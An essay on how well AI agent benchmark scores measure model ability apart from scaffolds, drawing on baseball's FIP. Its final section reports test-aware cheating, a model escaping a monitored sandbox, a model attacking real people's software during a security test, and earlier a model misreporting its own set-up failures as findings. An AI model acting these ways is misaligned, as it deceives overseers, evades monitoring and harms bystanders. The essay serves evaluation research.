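Hardy and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and gave each model an adjusted score for the part of its performance that should carry over to new tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds. They compared this score and the model's plain average with results on four benchmarks from outside the leaderboard. Two of these, SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench, overlap with benchmarks on the leaderboard, so for those comparisons they removed the overlapping benchmark and recalculated both scores.

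They measured agreement with a rank correlation that compares pairs of models, so the table also gives the number of pairs ranked in the same order.

| Outside benchmark | Models | Correlation, plain average | Correlation, adjusted score | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 7 | .429 | .714 | 15, then 18 of 21 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | .524 | .810 | 16, then 19 of 21 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | .565 | .765 | about 149, then 168 of 190 |
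| τ²-bench Core | 6 | .333 | .867 | 10, then 14 of 15 |

On average, the correlation rose from .463 to .789, so the share of pairs in the same order rose from about 73% to 89%. This seems to be the closest AI research has come to the test FIP has to pass. The outside results came from different tasks and often from different scaffolds, though they weren't later results, as next season's ERA would be.

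The samples are small, though. On three of the four benchmarks, the improvement amounts to three or four pairs of models. When Hardy and colleagues resampled the models to see how much the improvement might vary, all four ranges included zero. The range for SWE-bench Verified was −.045 to .503. However, there was an improvement on all four benchmarks, and leaving out any single model never reversed the result.

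They also ran a combined analysis of 52 observations, which kept results from different SWE-bench leaderboards separate instead of averaging them. The adjusted score again did better, with a correlation of .632 compared with .430. Many of the observations are repeated results for the same models, so 52 overstates the amount of independent evidence.

The plain average was also a fairly weak baseline. Most models ran on only some of the benchmarks, and the average doesn't adjust for which ones they missed. A model that skipped SciCode, where all the scores were very low, would look better than an equally capable model that ran on it. Much of the adjusted score's improvement over the plain average could come from correcting for hard benchmarks and weak scaffolds, and little or none from removing the effect of how well particular models and scaffolds fit together. Testing this would require comparing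 the adjusted score with an average that corrects only for benchmark difficulty.

Even if the adjusted score is better overall, it doesn't settle which of two closely ranked models is better. For many such pairs, Hardy and colleagues put the probability that one is really better than the other near 50%.

### Combining many benchmarks into one number

An evaluator can also hope that scaffold effects average out over enough benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines about 40 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The slope is how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model far below a benchmark's difficulty scores near zero or at chance, and one far above it scores near 100%. Scores are informative only between these extremes, so comparing an old model with a new one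 requires a series of overlapping benchmarks.

The index resembles the equation in *Agent Psychometrics*, but it uses whole benchmarks instead of tasks and has no term for the scaffold. Epoch acknowledges that its capability estimates can vary with how models are evaluated. If different benchmarks use different scaffolds, some of the luck in matching models with scaffolds will cancel out. But if a model works unusually well or badly with most scaffolds, its index score will still reflect that.

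Combining benchmarks makes sense only if they measure something in common, and they do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, and it accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive, so models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The method needs a score for every model on every benchmark, so Epoch estimated each missing score from those of the five most similar models. This may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

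Only one other pattern in what was left over stood out from random noise, and only barely. Models that scored high on it did well at using computers and completing long tasks, but badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch called the pattern "Claudiness".

Epoch attributes this pattern to Anthropic's focus on training Claude models for agentic coding. But the benchmarks that favor Claude models include OSWorld and The Agent Company, where a model can't do anything without a scaffold, so the pattern could partly reflect how well the models suited the scaffolds in use. Epoch's table of scores doesn't record the scaffold, so we can't use it to separate the two explanations.

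A similar general factor appears without agent scaffolds. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Models answer the questions in its six benchmarks without tools, and the benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, science and following instructions. One general factor predicted held-out answers fairly well, with an accuracy of .90 on the scale that Ge and colleagues used. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to .95.

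As with Claudiness, the variation in scores that the general factor didn't explain seemed to depend on training. Models tuned to follow instructions scored higher than their general ability predicted on the instruction-following benchmark, and lower than predicted on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories and puzzles.

*AI Cartography* also compares the leaderboard's ranking with the general factor, after correcting for influences such as who submitted a model and how it had been tuned. The rank correlation was .86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the models in the top 1% did. The main results don't include a test against outside benchmarks, so we can't tell which ranking was more accurate at the top.

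### Two models that tie on the index

Epoch has also tested models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and the index could be used to predict these results. People grade the work by hand against the standards for human employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% means the work met 65% of the grading criteria, and that a model would need 100% before Epoch could hand over the task.

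In October 2026, two models with similar index scores also performed similarly on the work tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Both models averaged 65% on the work tasks.

The index did badly the next month. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the successors of both models, which roughly tied at the top of the index. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor had also averaged 65%, although the index rated it lower. If the tasks and the grading were comparable in both rounds, whatever raised GPT-6.2 Astra's index rating didn't help it with this work.

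Two comparisons can't establish whether the index is a good predictor, just as Burba's seasons can't establish whether FIP is. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a few unusual results could move an average by several points. Still, 17 points is a lot for chance alone to explain.

A likelier reason is that one number doesn't show where each model is strong. Epoch also calculates the index for individual subjects. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering to Fable 5.1's 167. If the newer models differ in the same way, they could tie on the index and still be far apart on a particular kind of work.

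Another test of professional work gave the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. No single number could have predicted both results. FIP avoids this problem because its weights all come from one outcome, the runs that each event tends to produce. A pitcher with 30 more strikeouts and 20 more walks than another can have the same FIP, and the formula still estimates runs for both. The index has no equivalent of runs, and buyers of AI want many different kinds of work.

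The scaffold may also have contributed to the 17 points, since the work tasks require models to gather context and use tools. It's easy to mistake a fault in the set-up for a weakness of the model. GPT-6 Astra itself made this mistake in the October round, when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

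### Is there an AI equivalent of the strikeout?

Statisticians can calculate FIP because the official record lists strikeouts, walks and home runs separately. They need only one line of figures for each pitcher and no information about his teammates.

An agent's record has no events that are free of the scaffold in this way. Before each action, the scaffold determines which tools the model can use and which earlier results remain in its context. If a model repeats a command that has just failed, it may have misinterpreted the error message, or the scaffold may have dropped the message from a summary. Counting individual actions instead of finished tasks therefore wouldn't isolate the model's contribution.

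Questions that a model can answer in one reply, without tools, are the closest equivalent to a strikeout because they remove the memory, the tools and the loop of acting and checking. The score still depends on the prompt, the answer format and the grader, and changing these can also reorder models, as Gringras found when he replaced multiple choice with written answers.

Tool-free questions can probably replace agentic tests for a rough ranking of very different models. In Epoch's analysis, GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, had the largest weight in the general dimension (.30), and SWE-bench Verified's weight was also substantial (.23). A model's answers to science questions therefore give some indication of how well it fixes software. But the questions don't test whether it can recover from its own mistakes or keep track of an hours-long job. Claudiness suggests that models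 with similar general ability can differ on such work.

A pitcher's strikeouts happen in the same games as the runs that FIP estimates, while tool-free questions are a separate test from the agentic benchmarks. To build something like FIP from tool-free scores, researchers would have to find the weights that best predict agentic results averaged over many scaffolds, then test those weights on new models in new scaffolds. Nobody seems to have published such a formula.

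SWE-bench Pro and GSO each run every model in one fixed, minimal scaffold, so no model's published score benefits from a better scaffold than the other models had. This makes much of the statistical adjustment unnecessary, and it's a sensible way to follow progress over time. But it doesn't give a scaffold-independent score, because it can't show how the same models would compare in other scaffolds. It may also put a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to work in a more elaborate scaffold.

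Simplifying the scaffold further doesn't produce a score for the model alone, because a model needs some way to read files and run commands to repair a large program. Without one, every model scores zero, so there is no meaningful scaffold-free score for the minimal scaffold to approximate.

A direct test of any of these scores would require results for a few dozen models in the same four or more scaffolds. Researchers could calculate each score from all but one of the scaffolds, use it to predict the models' ranking in the remaining one, and repeat this for each scaffold. They would compare these predictions with those from each model's plain average over the same scaffolds. The additive method in *Agent Psychometrics* could only match that average, because every model would have a result in every scaffold. To predict better than the average, a score would have to give more weight to the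 parts of a model's record that carry over between scaffolds, as FIP does with strikeouts.

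## Where does the comparison with baseball fail?

AI benchmarks differ from baseball seasons in ways that better statistics can't always fix, so even a score that predicted how models would rank in new scaffolds could be misleading.

### Scaffold effects are not luck

Most of the variation in BABIP over a season is luck, so a pitcher who had a bad year can expect a better one without changing anything. A model's score won't recover this way from a bad scaffold. If the scaffold deletes error messages that the model needs, it will delete them in the next run too, and the score will stay low until someone fixes the scaffold.

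A scaffold's effects are "noise" only when the question is about the model, because anyone who uses the finished system gets those effects every day. Scaffolds are more like fielders and ballparks than luck, because the effects of fielders and ballparks also persist for a pitcher who stays with his team.

Evaluators can correct the forecast by using the correlation for the change they are predicting, whether that is a rerun or a new scaffold. In the invented crossed study, scores correlated at .93 between reruns and .61 between scaffolds. A model that scored 10 points above average should therefore score about 9.3 points above average in a rerun, but only about 6.1 in a different scaffold. Evaluators can also read a scaffold's code and logs to find out why it helped or hurt, which is how Gringras discovered that his map-reduce scaffold was leaving out the answer options.

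### Leaked answers follow the model

McCracken looked for persistence because a skill should last, but memorized answers also persist. A model that memorized a bug fix during training has that fix available in every scaffold. Stanford AIMS Lab illustrated the problem with an invented benchmark, but there is now a real case.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs from open-source Python projects, whose code and fixes are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the first warning sign was GPT-5.2 solving 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that was missing from the task description, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning which release of the software had introduced it.

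OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite both from a task's ID alone. OpenAI published examples but not how often this happened, so its test doesn't show how much leakage raised any model's score.

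The scores are another clue. OpenAI asked engineers to check 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that demanded a particular function name without telling the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts this at about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports a top score of 97% by September 2026, which means failing only 15 tasks. Unless someone had repaired the tests, the top system must have passed at least 67 of the flawed tasks. A good model can guess some unstated requirements, but probably not this many.

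Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, tried to measure the inflation. They give a model the beginnings of code snippets that are rare outside a project. If it often completes them exactly, the project was probably in its training data. They then check whether the bug fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Removing the tasks flagged by both checks lowered the success rates of the top ten systems on medium-difficulty tasks by more than a fifth, so a system at 50% would fall below 40%.

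Some of that drop may have occurred because the flagged tasks were easier than others in the same difficulty band. The effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that newer models generalize better. Such uneven inflation would most distort comparisons between old and new models.

The fact that an answer is public doesn't prove that a model learned it. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) examined nine benchmark configurations on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found that leakage was possible on most of them but confirmed in fewer cases. It also questions a common piece of evidence for leakage, which is that models can name the files involved in a bug more accurately on SWE-bench Verified than elsewhere. The unusually well-specified issues in SWE-bench Verified could explain some of that difference.

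A model that repeats nearly the same solution to a problem may have memorized it. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes checking for this by giving a model the same problem in several isolated sessions and measuring how much its solutions vary. Solutions to a bug with only one obvious fix should also vary little, so the test works best on problems that programmers could solve in many ways.

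New tasks are a better check. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), software experts wrote 100 original tasks for codebases they knew, kept 76 of them private, and compared the set with 93 public benchmark datasets to rule out copies. But they chose tasks that current leading models did poorly on, which may disadvantage the models used to select them.

Leaks can also come from the set-up. SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, includes each project's files. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. An evaluator can fix this kind of leak by deleting the history and running the models again, but nobody can easily delete what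 a model has memorized.

### Training aimed at a benchmark

A developer can also train a model to do well on a benchmark without giving it the answers. Errors in the benchmark's answer key can be used to detect this. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical model to find questions whose official answers looked wrong, then checked which reward models (models that score other models' responses, usually to help train them) agreed with those answers. One leading reward model agreed with them 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers.

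A capable model's answers should differ from the answer key where the key is wrong, so unusually frequent matches there suggest that the model had been exposed to the benchmark or that its developer had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. The answers may also match just because they reflect the same tastes as those of the people who wrote the key.

Evidence from ordinary scores is weaker. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues found that the identity of a model's submitter explained about 9% of the variance in Open LLM Leaderboard scores, more than the model's architecture did. Some submitters may have trained their models for the leaderboard, but others may simply have been better at training models. Hardy and colleagues warn against treating the 9% as the effect of particular people.

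Pitchers can train for their statistics too, but the results are much less likely to mislead. A pitcher who works only on strikeouts and gets more of them has put more batters out in real games. A benchmark task, such as fixing a bug that has already been fixed, is only a sample of the work people want done, so a model trained for the benchmark can score higher without getting better at that work. Stanford AIMS Lab gives an example of how this could happen with safety tests, in which developers tune their models to a benchmark that regulators rely on and get high scores without addressing the real risks.

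Comparing models on old and new tasks of similar difficulty would reveal leaks and narrow training. If one model scores 15 points lower on the new tasks than on the old ones, and the others score 3 points lower, about 12 points of the first model's old score probably came from leaks or narrow training.

### Graders that are consistently wrong

A grader that makes the same mistake every time looks reliable when an evaluator reruns it. To catch the mistake, someone has to grade the same outputs by another method.

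SciCode, a benchmark for scientific programming, had faulty tests and reference answers. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) corrected them and regraded the models' original outputs, which raised DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview from 6 solved problems to 19. The paper also corrected the task descriptions and ran the models again. Regrading alone accounted for only 20–35% of the total improvement on individual steps.

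Graders can also be too lenient. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review code that had passed the benchmark's automated tests, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written it. The Decoder reports that the share of code the maintainers would have accepted was about 24 percentage points below the automated score. METR had already adjusted for how often maintainers reject the original human fixes. Many of the rejected changes had basic functional errors. The estimate is rough because it relies on four reviewers from three projects, but the gap is too large to ignore.

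The same benchmark therefore has tests that reject correct code and tests that accept bad code. SWE-Bench Pro has both problems too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents then judged 200 of them to be broken, while a separate group of software engineers counted 249. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation it had given the benchmark five months earlier.

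Over eight months, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. A model at 80.3% fails 144 tasks, so it must pass at least 56 of the 200 broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests loose enough to let incomplete work through. A broken task can therefore raise or lower a score, and the total doesn't show which.

Grading errors tend to affect scores more than rankings:

- *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected wrong labels in an image-recognition benchmark, and about 95% of pairs of models stayed in the same order.
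- *Benchmark Factory* (2026) compared graders from two developers. They ranked the coding agents identically, but one gave scores about 11.5 points higher.
- *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) applied a benchmark's updated grading rules to 17 old submissions for simulated banking tasks. Only 4 of the 136 pairs changed order, but one model rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

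The last case shows that a few reversals can still matter to a developer. When the same study regraded older results on airline tasks, 77 of 800 verdicts changed, some in each direction, and two models swapped places in the ranking.

Regrading sometimes finds almost nothing wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to regrade nine models' answers to cybersecurity questions after GPT-5.4 had graded them. The two graders agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and the score for GPT-5.4's own answers differed by less than a quarter of a point. This largely rules out favoritism, but both graders could still make the same mistake, so human graders should mark at least a sample of the answers.

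Evaluators who review failures need to record what caused each one, because only the model's own errors should lower its score. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), reviewers attributed each apparent failure to the model, the grader or the benchmark. They counted a rule that rejected a correct formula in an unfamiliar form as a grader error, and a problem that lacked a necessary assumption as a benchmark error.

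### Scaffolds built for one model

Pitchers on the same team share fielders they usually didn't choose, whereas an AI developer can choose its model's scaffold, design it around how the model tends to work, and train the model inside it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be doing this with Claude and Claude Code. The way the model works would then be partly learned from the scaffold, so it would make less sense to separate the model's contribution to a score from the scaffold's.

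There is little evidence for this. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, but Gundlach and colleagues say they can't show from their data that joint tuning was the reason. Claude Code seems to have been tested only with Claude models on that benchmark, so it may just be a good scaffold for any model.

In METR's comparison of time horizons, neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor GPT-5 did better in its developer's own product than in METR's scaffolds. This is evidence against a large advantage from using the developer's own scaffold. Both models date from 2025, though, and developers may since have trained their models more with their own scaffolds. Kimi K2.7 Code had a somewhat higher average in its developer's scaffold than in Claude Code, which is consistent with a modest advantage.

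A better test would swap the scaffolds. Suppose two developers' models got these invented scores:

| | Developer A's scaffold | Developer B's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 64% |
| Model B | 62% | 68% |

Each model scores higher with its home scaffold. The average home advantage is (70 + 68 − 64 − 62) ÷ 2, or 6 points. This calculation cancels out any overall difference in quality between the two models or the two scaffolds.

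The 6 points still wouldn't show that training caused the advantage, because the developer may have built the scaffold around a finished model. Running the developer's older models in the scaffold, using only those that predate it, would help settle this. If they got the same advantage, training inside the scaffold couldn't explain it.

A customer who plans to use developer A's complete product can rely on the 70%, but a company that wants to put model A into its own software should look for results in scaffolds that developer A didn't build.

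### What replaces the next season?

A pitcher gets a new season every year, with new games and new luck, but a model with fixed weights (the numbers set during training) doesn't automatically get a second set of results to compare with its first. If it had one, a low correlation between the two sets couldn't come from a change in the model's ability. That would remove one difficulty McCracken had with pitchers, whose ability changes as they age.

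A successor model's score can't stand in for a pitcher's next season, because the successor is a different model. Forecasting its score from the old model's is like forecasting a new pitcher's results from those of the pitcher he replaced. The forecast may be accurate, since the same scouts and coaches worked with both pitchers, but that accuracy would reflect how consistent the organization is.

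Several kinds of repeat can stand in for a season.

| Repeat | What is new | What could still repeat without ability |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks, same set-up | The model's random choices | Leaked answers, lucky choice of tasks, fit with the set-up |
| New tasks, same set-up | The tasks as well | Fit with the set-up |
| New tasks, new set-up | The scaffold, prompt and grader as well | Mistakes common to both graders |

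Testing a model on new tasks in a new set-up is the closest match to a pitcher changing teams between seasons, and it is the hardest kind of test to game. *Beyond Passing Tests* lists two software benchmarks, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, that keep adding tasks. LiveCodeBench Pro used to add programming contests every quarter, but its last public set covers July to September 2025. Anyone testing a 2026 model would have to apply the same method to more recent contests.

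For the comparison to be fair, every task must be newer than the latest training cutoff of any model in the group, because otherwise some models may have trained on the answers. Every model must also attempt the same tasks, because one batch may be harder than another.

### The average score or the best one?

Baseball has a fixed number of teams, so an analyst can calculate average fielding, but there is no fixed set of scaffolds to average over. An evaluator who includes ten variants of ReAct will get a different average from one who includes ten unrelated designs, and neither is wrong. An average over scaffolds therefore needs a stated purpose. To measure performance in ordinary use, Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing models in the scaffold that people will use. To find a model's maximum capability, they recommend trying several scaffolds and taking the best result.

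Safety evaluators often need to know the highest score a model can reach with any scaffold, because a criminal needs only one that works. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has described scaffolding as a key factor in extending what AI can do, according to techUK, a technology trade association.

The choice can reverse a ranking, as these invented scores show:

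| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Scaffold 3 | Scaffold 4 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 62% | 61% | 63% | 61.5% | 63% |
| Model B | 45% | 50% | 48% | 75% | 54.5% | 75% |

Model B's 75% may be the most important number in the table for a safety evaluator, even though it would count mostly as error in a study that ranks models across scaffolds.

Taking the best score from several scaffolds tends to overstate performance, because the highest score is likely to have benefited from luck. If four scaffolds are equally good and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the highest will typically be about 2.5 points too high. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

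It is harder for evaluators to avoid underestimating a model, because a much better scaffold may exist that nobody has tried. This was the case for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 until Zeng and colleagues built Schema. A best score is therefore only a lower limit on what a model can do, and it is more informative when the evaluator reports how much effort went into finding it.

### Models that suspect a test

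Pitching over a season is a pitcher's actual job, whereas an AI evaluation usually stands in for later use. The evaluation can therefore mislead if a model distinguishes the test from later use and behaves better during the test.

Models now often consider whether they are being evaluated. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

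A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act on the thought. If it has the same suspicion during ordinary work, it may also behave the same way there as it does in tests. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43% of the audit's transcripts showed signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic said little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

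A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then repeated it with one added sentence to tell them it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

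The newer model cheated less in both versions, but the sentence doubled its lead, from 23 points to 46. These results come from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. But they fit another of peralice's observations. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of a larger set of artificial traps, but it exploited a flaw in an ordinary Terminal-Bench task.

Capability scores are less exposed to this problem, because suspecting a test doesn't give a model an ability it lacks. For example, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out any steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Knowing it was being tested wouldn't have helped. A model could deliberately do badly, so a capability score may be too low, but awareness of the test can't easily make it much too high. Scores for good behavior are more exposed, because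 a model that is able to cheat can choose not to when it suspects a test.

One AISI experiment measured both capability and behavior. Researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor watched their actions. According to 凤凰网, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. When it tried, it escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% shows what the model can do, while the refusals are behavior that might become rarer if the model believed the situation was real.

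More runs can't correct this kind of bias, but evaluators can treat the signs that a task is a test as another facet. They can run the same task with and without those signs, as peralice did, and report how much each model's results differ. This will still miss anything a model would do only when it was sure that nobody was testing it.

Bad behavior in a test is informative even if the model suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because they recognize tests.

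Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real.
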